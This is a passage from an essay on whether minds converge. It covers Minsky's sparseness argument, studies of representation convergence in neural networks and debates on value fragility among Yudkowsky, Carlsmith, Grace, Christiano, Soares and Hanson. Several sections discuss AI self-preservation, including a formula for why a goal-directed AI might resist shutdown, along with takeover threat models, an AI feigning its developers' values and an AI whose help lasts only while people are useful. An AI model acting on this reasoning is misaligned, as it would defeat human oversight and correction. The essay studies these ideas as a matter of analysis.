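Examples of convergence show that it happens, but they don't explain which features of a mind should converge. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, offered an explanation in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He thought people could converse with aliens because both would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak", but they are more specific than most.

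One argument for convergence is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and to manage them it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. It also needs to break hard problems into easier ones, remember what worked, and plan before filling in details. A creature that perceived every scene as a single whole could not learn from experience. Fifty features, each present or absent, can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so without grouping features into objects the creature would never meet the same situation twice.

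Minsky's other argument, which he called the sparseness principle, came from an experiment. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing all possible Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers, starting with those that have the fewest rules. Of the few thousand they examined, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

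Minsky concluded that any search through simple processes will find arithmetic early. Anything similar but not identical to arithmetic is far more complicated, so the search will find it much later, if ever. As a schoolboy, he had spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of two. Every version failed, and he expected aliens to fail in the same way.

Unlike the map of mind design space, the sparseness argument includes a process that makes some minds more likely than others, a search that tries simple things first. The argument therefore applies only to simple things. Minsky wrote that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can have many variations. If human emotions are as intricate as Tooby and Cosmides believed, sparseness gives us a reason to expect that aliens can count, but no reason to expect that they feel guilty. We also can't tell by introspection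 which ideas are simple. Minsky pointed out that standing on two feet feels easy but takes very complex machinery.

Minsky also attached the condition that the aliens must be "motivated to cooperate", and he allowed that very advanced aliens might have concerns we could not understand. David Gire and Dominic Sivitilli, who study octopuses, are more pessimistic. According to Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part III*, they suppose that we might find some technological civilisations incomprehensible and could at most exchange useful astronomical information with them. Minsky could accept much of this, since two species could discuss a planet's orbit and still have no idea what matters to each other.

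### Evidence from a single planet

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if the history of life started again, it would probably produce very different creatures and nothing like humans. Conway Morris wrote partly in reply to him. Their disagreement is hard to settle because all known life belongs to one family tree. Mariscal (2014), in *Universal Biology*, accepts that this is a sample of one but thinks it calls only for caution. Geometry is the same everywhere, for example, and the ratio of surface to volume limits how large an unassisted cell can grow. If life must solve certain problems wherever it exists, and those problems have few solutions, the same outcomes should keep appearing.

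This reasoning is sound, but it depends on showing that a problem has few solutions. Counting clever species is a poor way to show this, because they are not independent trials. Apes, elephants and dolphins are all mammals, and even octopuses share more with us than their appearance suggests. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave MDMA to a few octopuses from a normally solitary species, and the animals spent more time close to another octopus. MDMA makes people more sociable by acting on serotonin, a chemical messenger that both lineages probably inherited. An AI has not inherited this chemistry, so we can't expect it to share whatever traits crows, octopuses and humans owe to their common ancestors.

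Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, while eyes have evolved dozens of times. This suggests that such intelligence is difficult to reach or seldom useful. The single case on Earth isn't strong evidence that intelligence is likely to evolve on other planets. People could only find themselves on a planet where it had evolved, so they would observe at least one case whether it was common or extremely rare across planets.

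### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Artificial neural networks provide many more trials. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained in different ways, on different kinds of data, are converging on the same internal model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we perceive are like shadows of a deeper reality. The paper treats photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world.

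A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists, so each input has "neighbours". To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then found the ten nearest neighbours of every item in each. The score is the average proportion of neighbours that the two models have in common:

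score = shared neighbours / 10.

Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their nearest neighbours by chance, for a score of 0.01. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

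"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, large networks are more likely than small ones to find the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The last reason resembles Minsky's sparseness principle.

They also proved a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things that don't. With enough data, such a network will represent the similarity of two events a and b, up to a constant, as

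ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If rain and thunder each occur in 10% of moments and together in 5%, the similarity is ln 5, or about 1.6. If they were unrelated, it would be 0. These probabilities belong to the events, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions should arrive at the same number. The proof requires, however, that every event has exactly one picture and one description and that neither leaves anything out. It is hard to photograph the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech".

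In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned these measurements, finding two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which inflates some measures of similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by measuring how similar the models looked when the captions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures. After the correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and a standard measure of similarity based on the whole arrangement of items fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each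 other, but not on the overall arrangement.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even comparing neighbours is misleading with only 1,024 items. Two librarians might choose the same ten books as most similar to *Moby-Dick* from a shelf of a thousand, but quite different ones from a library of millions. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In one example, the vision model matches a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a car of the same model in any pose. The researchers found that among the newest language models, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer resembled vision models more closely.

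Two later papers partly defend convergence. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links. More capable models shared more of the same links, though the links' lengths differed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of those shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the old one. They also attributed at least part of the fall that Koepke's team reported to a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among millions of items than among a thousand. They think the studies disagree because some tests are stricter than others, and that whether networks converge on an overall map is still an open question.

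The safest conclusion is that vision and language models group things alike at a coarse level. This could be because both reflect reality, but people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may have learned the same human habits of noticing and naming. Huh and colleagues also mention that AI researchers often try to imitate human thinking, which could make their systems look alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Nearly all of this evidence concerns how networks classify what they are given. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have barely explored whether the similarity extends to networks that predict the effects of actions.

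### Abilities, concepts and means

In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave rooks a tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. The birds dropped stones into the tube until the water rose enough for them to take the worm. A person could have predicted this solution by thinking about the problem, but few people would have predicted from their own tastes that the birds would work so hard for a worm.

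Convergence of abilities helps people predict how a mind will pursue its goals, if they already know those goals. It supports Heal's version of simulation, in which one follows the reasons for an action, so a rook doesn't need human feelings for people to simulate it.

Shared concepts also help us communicate with an AI. If it divides the world into roughly the same categories as we do, we can describe a situation to it and understand its answer. Coarse agreement may not be enough for difficult cases, such as whether a misleading but true statement counts as a lie. Understanding a concept also doesn't make anyone care about it, as shown by con artists, who have to understand trust at least as well as their victims do.

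Minds with very different aims may also converge on the same *instrumental* goals, pursued only as a means to something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any AI with a goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal from being changed. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. It resembles Minsky's point that every problem-solver has limited time and materials.

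Suppose an AI has a chance p of achieving its goal if it keeps running and a chance q if somebody switches it off. If achieving the goal is worth V to it, it gains

(p − q) × V

by staying on. It will resist being switched off if this is more than the cost of resisting. V might measure paperclips or mathematical proofs, and the calculation would be the same. We can therefore predict that such an AI may resist without asking how we would feel in its place.

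Someone who imagines that the AI is afraid of death may make the same prediction, but the two explanations lead to different predictions in other cases. If a better AI is ready to take over the task, q is at least as high as p and the AI has no reason to resist, whereas a frightened person would still want to live. But the calculation assumes an AI that consistently pursues a goal and considers the effect of being switched off. It may not describe a system that works mostly by habit, or one whose developers have successfully trained it to accept being switched off.

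### Why cleverness need not bring kindness

We could guess what an AI wants from our own wants only if its final motives converged with ours, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for final motives. LessWrong's *Mind design space* attributes the emotions we can safely assume in any stranger to pressures in our ancestors' environment. Another mind would have a reason to develop them only if similar pressures had shaped it.

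Octopuses show that an animal can be intelligent without being very social. They can solve problems that many more social animals cannot, yet most live alone, the young grow up without their parents, and adults sometimes eat one another. The social feelings of crows and apes more plausibly come from living among individuals they know than from their ability to use tools.

Kindness might still converge among minds that have to live together. In Gilster and Cooper's *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the two writers discuss reciprocal altruism, in which individuals help others who are likely to help them later. In a simple model of it, helping costs c, the help one gets in return is worth b, and the two partners will meet again with probability w. Helping pays if

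w × b > c.

If a helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3, the chance of another meeting must be more than one in three for reciprocal help to be worthwhile. Human ancestors lived in small groups and met the same people for years, so evolution could favour genuine affection as a way of keeping such partnerships going. An AI could instead calculate each time whether to help. It would be a reliable partner for as long as it needed people, but could stop helping as soon as they had nothing more to offer, which would surprise anyone who had taken its help for friendship.

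## Is it enough that humans are more like each other than like an AI?

Relative similarity is the claim that any two humans are far more alike than a human and an AI in the respects that matter for prediction. It underlies Bostrom's comparison of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill. The claim can be true or false depending on how one completes the phrase "more alike", though it sounds obvious because a person and a data centre have little in common.

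### Three blanks to fill

To say how alike two minds are, one has to specify which features to compare, how to measure likeness, and what one wants to predict.

Whether a person is more like another human or an AI can depend on which features are compared. If an American starts a well-known English proverb, a chatbot will probably finish it as she would, and a Shiwiar hunter who speaks no English will not. If the features are hunger, pain and fear for one's children, the hunter is much more like her than the chatbot is. The way similarity is measured matters too. A car without brakes has about 99% of the parts of a car with brakes, but it is much more dangerous to ride in. Some predictions about people also depend on far more than others. Whether a colleague will want lunch depends on very little, but whether he will forgive an insult depends on his pride, his memory, his view of the person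 who insulted him and much else.

An invented example shows how these choices interact. Suppose two humans share 95% of the relevant features, and a human and an AI share 40%. Suppose also that a prediction made by consulting oneself holds only if the other mind matches in every feature it depends on. If the matches are independent, a prediction resting on k features holds with probability

sᵏ,

where s is the share of features in common.

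| Features the prediction rests on | Between two humans | Between a human and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 86% | 6% |
| 14 | 49% | 0.0003% |

Relative similarity holds in every row, and the advantage of being human grows as the predictions become more complicated. But in the last row, people who judge their neighbours by themselves are wrong slightly more often than right. Relative similarity can therefore hold even where humans can't reliably predict each other by empathy, so it explains people's success only with simple predictions.

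The independence assumption is unrealistic because features come in clusters. A mind with something like human anger probably also has something like resentment. If three features always matched or failed together, the AI's chance in the second row would be 40% instead of 6%. An average of 40% might also combine a perfect match in manners with no match in memory.

### How little it takes to discredit an intuition

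Explaining why humans can predict each other requires s to be high between humans, but discrediting someone's intuition about an AI requires much less. A person who reasons "I would resent being switched off, so it will too" is assuming that s is also high between humans and the AI. If the person has no independent reason for that assumption, a critic can discredit the intuition without showing that s is 40%, or even that it is low.

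Suppose nobody knows anything about s for a certain AI, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance that a prediction resting on k features holds is then

1 / (k + 1),

which is a quarter for three features and one in fifteen for fourteen. Nobody should be confident of a prediction with those odds, and the calculation assumes nothing about what is inside the AI.

The premise gives no reason to think that the AI lacks resentment, and it can stop being true. When Yudkowsky wrote his 2006 chapter, people had little independent reason to expect an AI to resemble them. Training on human writing now gives them a reason to expect resemblance in some features, so a critic has to argue about each of those features separately.

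### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness and little guilt or pity. A reader commenting on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* accepted that the capacity for pity is a complex adaptation, but objected that people vary greatly in how much pity they feel and that psychopaths feel none. The post allows for this by making an exception for single mutations that disable a whole mechanism, but psychopathy may not fit that exception very well. Researchers have not traced it to any single mutation, and psychologists usually measure it on a scale.

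Whether a psychopath's capacity for pity is broken or merely very weak hardly matters for predicting what he will do. Someone who lends him her savings will lose them either way. Suppose he shares 99 of her 100 relevant features. She can correctly predict from her own case that he will get hungry, enjoy flattery and dislike queues, but she will be wrong to predict that he would feel too guilty to cheat her, because guilt is the one feature they don't share.

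Nobody knows how much psychopaths' machinery differs from other people's, but their case suggests that a small difference in machinery can make a large difference in motive. If so, an AI that matched people in 99 features out of 100 would refute relative similarity but could still have the motives of a psychopath. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, go further and mention sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that AIs should be aligned with human preferences.

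### What everyone shares cannot settle a dispute

Z. M. Davis, an early commenter on the 2008 post, guessed that Yudkowsky was preparing to argue for a morality common to all humans. Davis objected that the things everyone has in common are "ipso facto irrelevant". In Davis's view, it makes little sense to tell a woman that her moral stance is contrary to human nature, because if it were, no human could hold it. Yudkowsky replied that the post was not meant for that purpose, though the following month he cited psychic unity as a reason to hope that people can resolve their moral disagreements.

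Davis is right that human nature can't show which side is mistaken when both sides are human. But "irrelevant" is too strong, because what people share can affect how a dispute ends. Two jurors who disagree about a verdict may come to agree because they count the same things as evidence. The objection is strongest for disputes that remain after both sides have heard all the arguments. How much those differences matter depends on what the two sides can do about them.

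### An even deeper atheism

In his January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if people with slightly different values had almost unlimited power. The "atheism" in the title is Yudkowsky's refusal to trust nature or intelligence to produce anything good by itself. Yudkowsky does trust human values, and Carlsmith asks whether Yudkowsky's own arguments are consistent with that trust.

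The main argument is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky held that a future could lose all its worth if its rulers lacked just one of the things humans care about. Rulers who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. If they didn't care about contact with reality, they might put everyone into machines that simulate a happy life. He also imagined an exact definition of worthwhile happiness, 1,000 bytes long, and thought that altering it slightly would sharply reduce the value of what an AI created by following it.

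Carlsmith thinks the nearest thing to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the principle that a measure becomes unreliable when people aim at it. Two sets of values may rank all familiar outcomes in nearly the same order. But a very powerful agent searches through outcomes nobody has encountered, where the rankings may no longer agree. The best outcome by one set of values might then be no better than a random one by the other.

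This argument isn't specific to machines, so Carlsmith applies it to people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or life inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards their ideal futures would be worthless, which would make them "paperclippers" relative to him, no better than an AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives a similar example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With enough power, the utilitarian might replace humans with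 efficient producers of pleasure and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God, and each would think the other had wasted the future.

Selfishness is a further difficulty, which Tyler raised about coherent extrapolated volition. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants good things for Sally, neither would be happy with the other in charge.

Further reflection might not bring people's values closer together. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects values in the same way. An AI that thought hard about its goals and removed the contradictions could therefore end up with almost any values. Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of connected parts with no clearly separate goal, so their final goals will depend on how they happen to sort it out. Carlsmith points out that human minds look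 similarly messy, and asks what part of the argument "doesn't apply to humans".

Taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that you should trust nobody but yourself, and not even your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't believe this and doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He wants to show where Yudkowsky's premises lead without changes or further evidence about humans.

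### How much difference is too much?

Yudkowsky thus treats human differences as small enough to ignore, while treating value as so fragile that small differences can ruin the future. It helps to write the requirement down. Let h be the typical gap between two people's values, a the gap between a person's values and an AI's, and t the largest gap that would still leave a future the person found worthwhile. To trust humans with the future and fear AIs, one needs

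h < t < a.

Even if humans are more like each other than like an AI, whether the AI is dangerous also depends on how much difference in values is tolerable. If value is so fragile that even the differences between humans exceed that threshold, other people are as dangerous as the AI. If the AI's difference from humans falls below the threshold, the AI is tolerable too. A single number can't capture how two sets of values differ, but this simplified model shows that comparing humans with AIs is not enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that AIs differ from humans psychologically far more than humans differ from one another, but this doesn't establish how much difference is tolerable.

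One reply is that h would shrink if people reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and the cross-cultural evidence on moral judgement does little to establish it. Another reply is that the universe has so many resources that selfish wishes would soon be satisfied, leaving the rest for shared goals. This is plausible for wishes like having a comfortable house, but less so for wishes like having more than one's neighbour. Carlsmith adds that if limited appetites solve the problem for humans, developers might also try to give AIs limited appetites.

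The third reply is that t is larger than Yudkowsky supposed. Suppose Sally chooses the future she rates highest out of a million. Suppose also that her scores and Bob's both follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of r. On average, the future she chooses will be worth r times as much to Bob as the best one he could have chosen himself, so he gets 95% as much when r = 0.95 and 40% when r = 0.4. In this model, value declines steadily as r falls and doesn't collapse, however many futures she can choose from. It collapses only if the correlation breaks down among extreme futures, or if one person gives no weight to something the other can't do without. Carlsmith accepts that defenders of fragility need to say much more about when and why that happens.

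Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that AI training produces errors of this kind. She notes that Yudkowsky's examples remove one value completely, whereas a system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, so faces are fragile too in Yudkowsky's sense, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out one of the values.

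Grace also argues that human values form a region rather than a single point. Even one person might arrive at different values depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than another human in charge. Incentives can restrain agents whose values fall in a larger surrounding region, which is why even very bad people usually avoid doing anything terrible. Grace expects this larger region to be smaller for more capable beings. She also makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share its developers' values, because its real values could be almost anything.

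Carlsmith's later essay helps to explain a weakness in the comparison with faces. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph is easier than producing the most catlike image possible, because producing that image pushes the concept to its limit. Programs that generate faces aim for typical ones, whereas a superintelligent AI that tried to create the best possible world would be doing something closer to producing the most catlike image. Grace's evidence is therefore more reassuring about AIs that act within ordinary limits.

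Yudkowsky has since moved away from the argument from near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that today's methods are too crude to produce an AI with values that close to human ones. He now relies on the distance between AI and human values, a, being very large. This allows t to be fairly large too, and the tension with human differences mostly disappears. But the case for fearing AI then depends on evidence that AIs' values are that distant, and a general argument about fragility can no longer replace that evidence.

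### Not having to find out

Carlsmith suggests questioning the assumption that one agent will control everything. Humans have never had identical values. They live together partly because they share norms, but also because laws, rivals and elections stop anyone from rearranging the world to suit themselves. He says that people now live with "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what others would do with unlimited power.

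An AI also doesn't have to be as much like a human if it only has to stay within limits. Suppose Bob and Sally both care about honesty and agree about nearly all everyday cases, but disagree about some bizarre hypothetical ones. Carlsmith argues that if Sally can be trusted not to lie her way into power, Bob probably can too. The same could be true of an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty. Optimising the universe for Sally's values would require a much closer match.

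A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that each new person also has somewhat different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. The reader concluded that a case against AI is probably flawed if it applies equally to babies, but admitted that AIs could still be dangerous if they were warlike or united against humans.

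Carlsmith doesn't think a balance of power among many AIs with different goals solves the problem. If agents who are indifferent to human welfare hold nearly all the power, humans will probably fare badly, whether or not those agents compete with each other. This can happen even if the different goals are compatible in principle. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would still compete for the energy to make them.

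### A millionth part of kindness

The size of t also depends on what people hope for. A superb future might require an AI with values very close to theirs, while survival might require only that it care about them a little.

Paul Christiano pressed this point in an exchange with Soares. He defined kindness as caring about whatever weak creatures happen to exist and helping them get what they want. He thought humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to this, even for creatures with no power to demand it. A millionth of our galaxy's stars would be at least a hundred thousand stars. Soares agreed that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling people's wishes in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

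Christiano argued that nobody has good grounds to be nearly certain that an AI would have no such kindness. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and they have some. Natural selection had little reason to remove such a small amount. Developers train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind, which seems at least as likely to produce a little kindness as whatever produced it in humans. He still gave about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

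Soares replied that there are many ways to care about weak creatures and that most of them wouldn't help. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, in which case only the most careful people would survive their wishes. He also asked whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He doubted that humans have the kind of kindness Christiano described. He thought that if people met a young alien species, they would probably try to teach it friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted.

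This objection is a strong reason to doubt that any kindness would be enough, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain that people will die. It shows that a little kindness could go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. Christiano's argument has a similar gap, since we can't infer how common kindness is among other minds from a single species that is kind.

Evolved aliens are an intermediate case between humans and AIs. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares (2022) expected humans to have more in common with aliens than with AIs built by anything like current methods, because aliens, like humans, would be products of natural selection. He still thought aliens might share almost no values with people. He wrote that empathy is a fairly reliable guide to other humans because they have similar brains, genes and evolutionary histories, and that aliens would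 have none of these similarities to us.

In a thought experiment that Christiano called implausible, people simulate the evolution of a civilisation on computers, test whether its members would treat others well, and give them control of the future if they would. The members would not need to resemble humans, as long as they were willing to do for another civilisation what he was proposing to do for them.

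### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, questions whether AIs are as different from humans as the similarity among humans suggests. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs are humanity's descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever in people shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants, and says that most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and markets so that AIs can work with people, and he expects those AIs to pass such tendencies on. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that people are willing to treat AIs as alien partly out of prejudice and partly out of fear of change.

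Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, divides this case into the claims that AIs will be more like us than people fear and that future humans will be less like us than people assume. He finds the first under-argued, because an AI can fit into the human economy, as con artists do, without having human values.

The second claim is a more serious problem for relative similarity. Hanson thinks human values have changed enormously over the centuries, mostly through competition and accident rather than by people reasoning their way to better ones. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz retells a conversation in which Grace suggested that biology might limit human values, whereas AIs could have any values at all. Hanson answered that humans are highly plastic and that this is the main lesson of anthropology.

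Under the invented figures from earlier, if each generation keeps 95% of the features of the one before and lost features never return, people share less than 40% of their features with their ancestors after eighteen generations, or about 450 years. They are then no more like those ancestors than like the AI. But if 70 of every 100 features belong to innate machinery, which changes far more slowly, the figure can't fall below 70% in that time. Grace's answer therefore depends on something like Tooby and Cosmides's view of human nature, and on the innate features being the ones that determine what people value. The evidence on moral judgement suggests that societies supply many of the features that determine values.

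Even if Hanson is right about drift, it doesn't follow that people should accept it. Carlsmith points out that our being glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values tells us little, since almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. The relevant question is whether the Greeks would be glad too after hearing our reasons. If they would still be horrified, people have reason to worry about their own descendants as well as about AIs.

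Hanson prefers to depend less on values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that strangers need only be similar enough to trade, make contracts and use law. For that, they must know what behaviour to expect from each other and speak languages that others can translate. *Prefer Law To Values* compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs a country that respects property rights. If the robots use the same law with each other as with people, breaking it to rob people would put the robots' arrangements with each other at risk.

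Living under shared law requires much less likeness than sharing values does, and current language models already meet the language condition. But law also needs force behind it. A psychopath may obey the law because the police are stronger than he is. Robots that held most of the power would need another reason to respect human property, and Hanson's best candidate is that they would find it hard to separate the laws protecting humans from the laws protecting each other.
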